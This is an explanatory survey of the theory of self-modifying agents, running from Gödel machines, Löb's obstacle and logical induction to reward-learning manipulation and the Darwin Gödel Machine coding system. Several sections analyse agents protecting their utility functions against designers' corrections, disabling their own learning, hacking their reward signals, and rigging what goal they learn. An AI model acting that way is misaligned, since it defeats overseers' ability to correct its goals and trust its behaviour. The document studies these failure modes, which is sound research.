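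Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce another one.

Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 per step. It finds a rewrite that takes 10 steps to install, during which it earns nothing, then removes the proof search and earns 1.5 per step. Switching earns 90 × 1.5 = 135, more than the 100 it would earn by never changing. But suppose the search would find, after 20 more steps, a rewrite that also takes 10 steps to install and then earns 3 per step. Waiting for it earns 20 + 70 × 3 = 230. "Carrying on unchanged" includes everything the search would later find, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false.

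The same comparison covers how a rewrite would affect later ones. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change has higher utility under the old one. It can also delete its proof search, which would make sense if the best it could do was press one lever forever.

The theorem is weaker than "globally optimal" suggests. It follows almost immediately from the target theorem, which already compares switching with waiting, and it holds only relative to the axioms and the search the machine started with. Most of the difficulty lies in supplying good axioms. They can allow for a wide range of possible environments, but that range must include the real one. They must also describe the computer itself. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine could prove only that a statement holds with some probability.

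### Valid proofs of bad changes

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose a Gödel machine runs the factory from the earlier example. Like the manager, it assumes that x units of labour produce −x² + bx, but because of the thief, true output is −x² + 10x − 8.

The machine starts with 5 units of labour and records an output of 17. It deduces from its axiom that b is 8.4, and therefore that 4.2 units would produce 17.64. The proof is valid, so the machine makes the change, but output falls to 16.36.

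The new record implies that b is about 8.1, which contradicts the earlier 8.4. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could now prove that any rewrite is an improvement, including one that closes the factory. As Schmidhuber points out, axioms that make only probable predictions can avoid such contradictions, because a surprising record is then unlikely rather than impossible. The machine could still get stuck with a wrong estimate, as the manager did.

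A mistake in the utility function is even harder to repair. A sign error like the one in Carey's example could lead the machine to prove that harmful rewrites are improvements. The machine would also use the mistaken function to evaluate any proposal to correct the sign.

Even if its axioms are true, the machine will be unable to make some good changes. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms covers arithmetic and a program can list them, some true statements cannot be proved from them. A useful rewrite may therefore have no proof, or one too long to find in the time available. Rice's theorem shows that, for any non-trivial question about what programs compute, no general method can give the right answer for every program. Schmidhuber replies that this result concerns infinite classes of cases, while a machine with a limited life faces only finitely many events.

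Schmidhuber also argues that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes without proof, as the manager could after a one-period experiment. Schmidhuber had earlier built programs that measured their rewards and undid changes that had not made rewards come faster, although he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory.

### Why a program cannot vouch for its own proofs

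Suppose a program that acts on proofs is to install a successor that does the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this in 2013. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the obstacle in a simpler design than Schmidhuber's. In this design, the program has a safe fallback action. An untrusted component may suggest another action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The program takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the fallback otherwise.

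Suppose such a program runs a factory, with "keep the present settings" as its fallback. It is considering a faster successor that has the same fallback and accepts proofs in the same formal system, T. Tomorrow the successor will see the day's orders and might then raise production, cut it or sell the machines for scrap. Before installing it, the program must prove that the successor will do at least as well as the present settings would. The argument seems easy:

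1. The successor's code guarantees that it will either keep the settings or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as the present settings.

The program can prove the first step by inspecting the code. The second step is the problem, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a formal system that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P,

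if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Let P be "selling the machines is at least as good as keeping the settings". If the program could prove the second step for this P, it could also prove P, even if the sale would be disastrous. A system that could prove the second step for every action would therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. The program also cannot rule out the sale by proving that T will never prove P, because a consistent T cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in T.

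The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The theorem assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P", and the following argument then works inside T. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves that it proves L, so it proves P, and by the assumption P is true. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then P". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T then also proves that it proves L, so it proves P.

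The program could skip the second step if it worked out what the successor would do for every possible set of orders, but that would mean doing all the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster or cleverer one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff a "Vingean Principle", under which a maker must base its trust in a successor on general facts about it, because the maker may be unable to predict what the successor will do.

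This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only the changes a machine proves to be improvements, but it suggests that those changes may be an unhelpful selection. If pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, there may be a short proof that the machine should delete its proof search and keep pressing. Proving anything about a rewrite that keeps the search but alters it slightly is much harder, because the rewrite's value depends on proofs that nobody has found yet.

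### The button that nobody presses

Gödel's and Löb's theorems imply that adding the second step as an axiom would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the harm this trust can cause.

A program's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have proved that waiting still leads to a press. It assumes that whatever it proves is true, so in both cases someone presses the button eventually. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing, and the program waits. The same argument works at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

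A program that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that its later proofs are reliable. It therefore fails to justify waiting and presses the button at once. This limitation keeps it from putting off the task forever, but also from approving a good successor. A remedy has to let it approve good successors without letting it put off the task forever.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is a ladder of formal systems. T₀ is ZFC, and each higher system is the one below it plus an axiom that whatever the lower system proves is true. A program that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, since T₇ implies that T₆'s theorems are true but not that its own are. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the program uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting higher would only postpone this, and each successor uses a weaker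 system than its predecessor.

Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an infinite sequence of systems in which each can trust the next only about statements that a computer could refute in finite time if they were false. "The factory never catches fire" is such a statement if the environment is computable, because a fire at any particular time would refute it, whereas no finite wait could refute "Someone will eventually press the button." A program can therefore approve an endless series of rewrites without relying on the argument that led to the button never being pressed.

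To compare utilities in this way, the program needs a discount factor or something similar. Suppose utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then the total is at most 10, and everything after the first 50 steps adds at most about 0.05 to it. A later cutoff makes the remainder as small as one likes, so the program can turn a comparison of two infinite sums into a series of finite checks. The method does not cover a program that gives equal weight to every future step.

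In a follow-up, *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) similarly proves that some proof-based programs can approve successors like themselves in environments that a particular kind of causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) can describe. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, every program in a sequence instead uses ordinary arithmetic as its formal system, and each can continue, quit or explode. A sensible sequence would continue for ever, but trust can fail depending on which utilities one program considers and what the next one tries to prove first.

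*escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the obstacle is an illusion, because any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe, from outside its formal system, that the system is reliable. On this view, the agent should accept a proof in that system from any source, including a successor. This is reasonable for a finished proof, but approving a successor means trusting proofs that do not exist yet. If the outside belief is strong enough for that, the program could use it to justify putting off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares note that the button argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, in any form. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities, ran into almost the same paradox.

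After a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Vingean Reflection* reported that existing solutions handled both the obstacle and the button example but were "by no means satisfactory". Because they passed the known tests, it was hard to say exactly what was wrong with them.

### Not knowing what one's knowledge implies

A program's axioms may imply that a rewrite of its code is worthwhile even though finding the proof would take a century. Uncertainty about what one's own knowledge implies is called logical uncertainty. Suppose the axioms determine whether a rewrite will gain 10 or lose 5, but the program has not worked out which. A Gödel machine makes the rewrite only if it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. A program that gave the gain a probability of 0.6 would expect a net gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 and would make the rewrite without a proof.

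Standard probability theory does not allow that 0.6, because it requires a probability of 1 for anything that follows from what the agent is certain of, and 0 for anything that contradicts it. An agent that met this requirement could never gain by thinking longer, because it would already know everything that thinking could reveal. It could still gain from a free forecast, as in Good's theorem, but not from a free calculation.

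Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory for agents that fall short of this standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it receives more proofs and computes for longer. These probabilities can be treated as prices in a market where a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited sum. If the prices of some recognisable class of provable statements stayed too low, a trader could make such profits by repeatedly buying those tickets, so the prices must rise in the long run.

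### How far a logical inductor trusts itself

The proof of Good's theorem requires that an agent's present beliefs be the weighted average of the beliefs it might hold after seeing new evidence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors meet similar conditions for their future beliefs, which can change through reasoning alone.

*Logical Induction* also proves a more specific form of self-trust. Suppose a logical inductor now gives a 30 percent probability to the claim that a rewrite will save time. On the assumption that it will later be more than 95 percent confident of the claim, it gives the claim a probability of roughly 95 percent or higher. It treats its later confidence as a sign that it will have found good reasons. To be consistent with its current 30 percent, it can give at most about a 32 percent chance (0.3/0.95) to becoming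 that confident.

This trust has to be slightly imprecise because some sentences are about the program's own future beliefs. Take the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false. So if the program assumes that its future probability will be exactly 0.5, it should now give the sentence a probability close to 0, which differs from the future one. But if it assumes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5. The self-trust theorem avoids the paradox by giving the present program only approximate information about its future probabilities.

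A logical inductor can therefore expect its later beliefs to be well founded without predicting them, while a proof-based program cannot in general expect the same of its later proofs. However, the guarantees hold in the long run and don't specify when a given probability will become reliable, and a program deciding today whether to rewrite itself needs a good probability today. The theorem also concerns the later beliefs of the same reasoning process, so the program cannot use it to decide whether to trust a successor with a different design.

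### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

To choose an action, a program needs more than good beliefs about logic. It must also compare its options, only one of which it will take. This comparison can go wrong if the program knows its own code well enough.

Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice and takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement P: "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P has a proof and the search is long enough, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the program takes the $5.

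Demski and colleagues look for self-trust among agents that maximise expected utility rather than search for proofs. They offer their results as mathematical sketches. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only future payoffs will refuse to pay. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore rewrite itself to pay on heads, if it could.

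An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin landed. It therefore pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself. It resembles the resolute chooser who keeps to a plan, except that it need not have made the plan beforehand.

Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, under a fairness condition that its utility depends on how it behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. But such an agent has settled every choice in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict. Planning for every possible situation is also not feasible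 for a powerful agent.

Realistic agents have to make at least some choices as they arise, and those choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $3.50 from red and $3 from green. It may therefore choose red both times, and would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together.

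A second theorem extends the result to agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that such coordination failures don't occur. It requires that whenever another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it would otherwise take. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it comes close to assuming the self-trust they set out to explain.

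## A self-modifying agent with small errors in its knowledge

A program that waits for a proof may never make a useful change to itself. An agent could instead make any change it expects to be an improvement, but it will sometimes be wrong, and its successors will inherit its mistakes. The damage depends on whether the agent would change its own goals and on what kind of error it makes.

### Why an agent would protect its utility function

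The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it values now. An agent that foresees this will refuse the change. The same reasoning applies to most goals, because a future self that no longer pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it.

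Omohundro allows three exceptions. The first is a utility function that refers to itself. For example, an agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function is zero should overwrite that function. The second is a utility function that takes up a lot of memory, since the agent may gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. He thinks both cases are unlikely in practice.

He finds the third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. Suppose a rival can take something worth 10 to the agent, and the agent would lose another 3 by retaliating. After a theft the agent would have no reason to retaliate, so the rival can steal without expecting retaliation. But if the agent first gives itself a strong desire for revenge and shows the rival its new utility function, the rival may leave it alone. If it does, the agent keeps the 10 and never has to retaliate.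 The agent makes the change because it expects a better outcome by the standards of its old utility function.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this exception to bargaining, promises and blackmail. The exception applies only if other agents can observe at least part of the agent's utility function. Miller et al. suggest that agents in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing others. An agent may sometimes be able to bargain better without replacing its values. London and Mohseni prove that a zero-sum conflict can become one from which both sides gain when one side works out its own values in more detail.

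### Three ways to value a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At each step, the paper's agent acts in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies later utilities by a discount factor.

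One example from Everitt and colleagues is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose that playing well earns an average of 0.6 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so continuing to play is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. After the change, the agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so its moves would earn about 0.1 per step by its original utility function. They compare three kinds of agent, which value this change differently.

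| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 60 | about 10 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goals alone. The hedonistic agent makes the change, because it scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then. In the worst case, it would afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent uses the right utility function but does not realise that the change will affect its moves, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident or damage its own circuits.

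By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally in the situations that actually arise. The agent assigns every possible observation a positive probability. If a new policy would choose a worse action than the present one after some observation, adopting it would lower the agent's current expected utility, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The same argument applies to each successor.

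This leaves the agent free to make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard (2012) had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily. Hibbard adds that such an agent can still improve its beliefs, because it learns its model of the world from past observations, whereas it uses its present utility function to judge the future effects of adopting a new one.

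Both results assume that a change affects only the agent's own later choices. Everitt and colleagues state this explicitly in their theorem, which requires that neither the agent's utility nor what it observes depend on the change itself. This assumption excludes all three of Omohundro's exceptions, since each involves some other effect, such as freeing memory or frightening a rival.

The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. If the chess agent's utility function rewards a signal that it has won, the agent can keep that function and hack the chess program to send the signal. Hibbard proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, an agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts a variable that stays the same on three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. The agent can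 also overwrite its observations. If it leaves them alone, it is right with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites them, it loses track of the variable and is right only half the time, so it chooses not to. Hibbard shows this by example and does not prove it for agents in general. His method also requires the agent's model to contain whatever the utility function refers to. An instruction to keep John Smith healthy is useless if nothing in the model corresponds to John Smith.

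### Four kinds of small error

A realistic agent that always chose perfectly could safely have the power to modify itself, at least by its own standards. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when it is only almost perfect. They consider four errors, the first three of which have a maximum size ε:

- **Poor optimisation:** the agent's choices may have an expected total utility up to ε below the best available.
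- **Wrong utility:** the utility it assigns to each step may differ from the correct one by up to ε.
- **Wrong beliefs:** the probability it gives to any event at the next step may be wrong by up to ε.
- **Wrong discounting:** its discount factor is lower than the correct one, which makes it too impatient.

An agent with only the first error chooses slightly badly despite knowing everything it needs to know. The last three are errors in knowledge, so an agent with only those still chooses perfectly according to what it mistakenly believes.

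If the correct discount factor is γ, the agent can get at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Tětek and colleagues prove the following limits on what it can lose from step t onwards:

poor optimisation: the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

wrong utility: 2ε/(1 − γ)

wrong beliefs: 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The formula for wrong discounting is longer but also does not depend on t. The table gives the limits for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, and for an impatient agent that uses 0.98 as its discount factor. Each figure is everything the agent could lose from that step on, valued at that step.

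| Error | Step 1 | Step 501 | Step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor optimisation | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Wrong utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Wrong discounting | 42 | 42 | 42 |

An agent with wrong utility can lose twice the size of its error at each step. Suppose it can earn either 1 or 0.98 at every step but values both at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each case. It is then indifferent and may always choose the worse option, losing 0.02 per step.

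For wrong beliefs, 99.5 is an upper limit, and the actual worst case may be less severe. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, a factory earns 1 per step until its machines break, and nothing after that. The machines never break on the safe settings, but have a 2 percent chance of breaking after each step on the risky ones. The agent believes the chance is 1 percent on both, so each belief is wrong by only 0.01, and it may choose the risky settings. If it does, it will earn an expected 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34, instead of 100. The small error in belief lowers expected earnings by about 66 because a breakdown is permanent and the agent takes the risk again at every step.

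An impatient agent can also give up a lot. Suppose it must choose between earning 1 per step for 35 steps and then nothing, and earning nothing for 35 steps and then 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.98, the options are worth about 25.3 and 24.7, so it chooses the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth about 29.7 and 70.3, so it gives up about 41 by choosing the first.

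In all three examples, the agent would lose just as much if it could not modify itself. Its successors will have the same mistaken knowledge and use it perfectly, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues they will choose no worse than the agent would have. The limits therefore don't grow, but two of them are already very large at the first step.

The model doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct its mistakes. It may protect a wrong utility function or discount factor as firmly as a correct one. Evidence could in principle improve its beliefs, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because it believes those trials waste utility. Like the factory manager, it could then be stuck with a wrong model, but it would refuse the change of taste that helped her.

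### Why poor optimisation gets worse

Suppose a program earns 1 per step by running a factory, discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.99 per step, and passes control to a successor at every step. It is willing to accept any chain of successors whose expected discounted total is within 0.01 of the best. In one such chain, the successors run the factory perfectly for 917 steps, and the next one closes it for good. The closure reduces the total by 100 as valued at step 918, but by only 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or about 0.0099, as valued at the first step, so the program may accept the chain.

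The deterioration can also be gradual. A loss of 0.01 today is equivalent to a loss of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, tomorrow, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 will tolerate a successor that falls short by about 0.0101. The permitted loss doubles about every 69 steps, so making the agent ten times more accurate at the start delays total loss by only about 229 steps.

A perfect optimiser with mistaken knowledge would reject this chain as long as its beliefs and utilities correctly described the closure, because it accepts no loss by its own standards, even one as small as 0.0099.

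An agent that kept its original policy would also be safe if that policy was within 0.01 of the best in every situation. At step 918, the agent would lose 100 by closing the factory, so it would leave the factory open. But Tětek and colleagues' theorem requires the agent to be nearly optimal only at the start, and a fixed policy that met only this requirement could include closing the factory at step 918. The danger of self-modification is that an agent may replace a policy that would keep making good decisions with one that looks good only from today's point of view.

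The limit also applies to the average loss across possible outcomes. Suppose a successor closes the factory immediately if it sees something that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. Its expected loss is also at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The agent may accept that successor at the first step, and if the rare event occurs, the owner could lose everything at the second.

The comparison with the other errors is slightly unfair, because the 0.01 for poor optimisation covers the agent's whole future, while the 0.01 for wrong utility applies at each step. An agent that loses 0.01 at every step through poor optimisation would have a total error of 1. Its permitted loss would start at 1 and reach 100 after about 460 steps. At first this is still small compared with the possible loss from wrong beliefs, so which error matters more depends on how long the agent will run.

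How much the loss matters also depends on why the future is discounted. If the owner cares so little about the distant future, the discounted loss from a closure at step 918 is less than 0.01, and she has no reason to object. But designers often discount because planning far ahead is difficult. Tětek and colleagues argue that the loss is then serious, because the people who depend on the factory at step 918 will value it as highly as anyone does today. Heavier discounting brings the danger closer. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error that is the same fraction of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after 88 steps.

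### How far the worst case is a guide

Tětek and colleagues' limits describe how a slightly imperfect agent could deteriorate. Nothing in their model makes the agent choose a chain of successors that ends in disaster, and they don't claim that every such agent will get worse like this. They also consider random errors in knowledge that are equally likely to go either way, and find cases where an agent with the numbers above loses an average of 0.5 from wrong utility and about 11 from wrong beliefs. They leave a similar analysis of poor optimisation to future work, so it is unclear how quickly a typical agent would get worse.

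Knowing about its own imperfection might not save the agent, because it would use the same imperfect reasoning to decide whether to be more cautious about changing itself. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that can reason about their own errors more precisely than they can plan in the world, since such agents might be more reluctant to self-modify.

The model lets an agent make any change at any step. Real systems have fewer opportunities, although small changes might add up to large ones over a long time. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that the agent knows exactly which policy it is adopting. Everitt and colleagues make the same assumption and name it as one to relax. "Wrong beliefs" in the table are mistakes about the environment, so the result that self-modification adds nothing to the loss from wrong beliefs does not cover an agent that misreads its successor's code.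 Such an agent could adopt a bad policy while aiming for a good one.

Perhaps the most important omission is outside correction. If people restored the original policy every 100 steps, the permitted loss from poor optimisation would return to 0.01 each time and never exceed about 0.027. This assumes that the agent would not resist. An agent that still had its original utility function would have little reason to resist, since the restored policy would serve that function at least as well. A successor whose utility function had drifted might resist.

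Correcting a wrong utility function is harder. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specify the first utility function incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. The limit of 2 assumes that the function is within 0.01 of the correct one in every situation. With an error of 0.5 per step, the agent could lose the full 100, and it would protect the wrong function just as carefully.

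### What a learner would protect

Designers could let the agent learn its utility function instead of fixing it in advance, but the agent needs some values to begin with. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no values would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Most starting values would give it a reason to prevent further changes to them. Armstrong thinks the problem is worse for an agent that learns while it operates, because its current values affect its actions and so have many opportunities to influence what it learns.

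Suppose an agent is booking a holiday for the traveller who may prefer the mountains or the sea. The agent will learn which she prefers before it books. Averaged over her possible tastes, the mountains are worth 6, the sea 4 and the town 7.

In one design, these averages are the agent's present utility function, and new evidence will replace them with the tastes of a mountain person or a sea person. The agent would then book the mountains with probability 0.6 and the sea with probability 0.4. By its present function, that is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, while booking the town is worth 7. A realistic agent would therefore switch off its own learning if it could, and book the town. Everitt and colleagues mention this problem and credit it to Soares.

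Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in 2011. As Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what it has observed. It scores a complete history h by

Σ P(U given h) × U(h),

where the sum runs over the functions U in the pool. This formula is the agent's real utility function, and it stays the same while the probabilities change. Learning the traveller's taste and then booking her favourite holiday is now worth 10, so the agent has a reason to keep learning.

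Both agents protect their utility functions, as Omohundro predicted. The first protects its present estimate of what the traveller wants, and the second protects its learning rule. Protecting the rule is clearly better for a learner, but it makes the rule as hard to correct as a fixed utility function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Dewey's agent relies on people to specify the starting probabilities and how evidence changes them, and that it is hard to specify a learning process that does not cause other problems. For example, an agent that learned what people want might give them a drug that made its job easier.

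### When an agent can steer what it learns

This could happen because the history h in the formula includes the agent's own actions. The agent can therefore raise its score either by doing well by the utility function that is probably correct or by raising the probability of a function that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts the answer as a goal. They assume that banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

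| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with both careers equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Either career, each independently and with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the process is **riggable**, which means the child can change the expected goal by choosing whom to ask. The child already knows both answers, so asking the mother teaches it nothing and only gives it the easier goal. Suppose the mother lives far away, and the journey lowers the child's reward by 2 whichever career it ends up with. Visiting her is worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is still more than 1, so the child goes. Yet a child who wanted to be a banker would lose 2 by going, and so would one who wanted to be a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with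 a riggable learning process may take actions that are certain to bring losses like this.

A process is **unriggable** if nothing the agent does can change the expected goal. The processes in the first two rows are both unriggable, since each goal has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks.

But an unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another example, an agent will play chess after a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. If the agent swaps the goals, it only has to lose, which is much easier than beating a good opponent.

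Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, calling a process **uninfluenceable** if the correct goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. The first row of the table meets this condition because the parents already agree, and the child can learn their view by asking either of them. The second row doesn't meet it. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that banking is the right goal after asking the mother, or that medicine is after asking the father, and no fact about the parents could make both conclusions correct.

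An agent with an uninfluenceable process has a definite utility function to discover, so Good's theorem applies to it, as it does to the traveller. A realistic agent would also have no reason to remove the process. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the agent considers a large enough set of environments, an unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one.

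They also describe a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy. If the default is to ask the father, the child's goal is the one he would have named, and a visit to the mother can no longer change it.

The child may still have to work out, without asking the father, what he would have said, and an agent with a poor model of the world could get this wrong. The designers must also choose the default. In the last row of the table, the child becomes a doctor if the father is the default and a banker if the mother is. Both versions are uninfluenceable, so the designers cannot use that property to decide which career would be better for the child.

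## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what scores better

The self-modifying agents in the last section were mathematical models, but researchers have built working programs that rewrite their own code. Many of these are coding agents, which use a language model to read, write and run software. A Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove that a new search tool or a reworded instruction will help a language model, so these programs make the change, run the new version on test problems and look at its score.

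### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it that changes. This code contains the agent's instructions, tools and working routine. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for displaying a file or overwriting all of it.

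The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. If not, the system discards it.

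The problems came from two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains reported issues from real Python projects, and Polyglot contains shorter exercises in several programming languages. Testing is expensive, so each new agent in the SWE-bench run first attempted only 10 problems. Agents that passed this stage attempted another 50, and only the strongest attempted a further 140.

The probability of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

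w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of problems it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solved a fifth of them and has no children gets about 0.047, so the system is about ten times less likely to pick it. But once the better agent has ten working children, its weight drops to about 0.045, and the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent.

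The system keeps weak agents because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's line of ancestors included two drops in score. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line, much as the factory manager stayed at 4 units of labour because she expected 5 to be worse.

### What the rewriting gained

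After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench problems in its test sample, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, the figure rose from 14 to 38 percent. The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering. For example, one agent could now replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and another made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best.

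Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive was clearly important. Without it, one bad change made every later improvement harder, and the system made almost no progress.

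The fourth row is the most informative about self-improvement. In that version, the starting agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never used their better tools to improve themselves further. It still gained 19 of the full run's 30 points on SWE-bench. The other 11 points are the best available estimate of how much the agents gained by working on their own improvement. That estimate may be too high, because the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and this version only about $10,000, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra computation.

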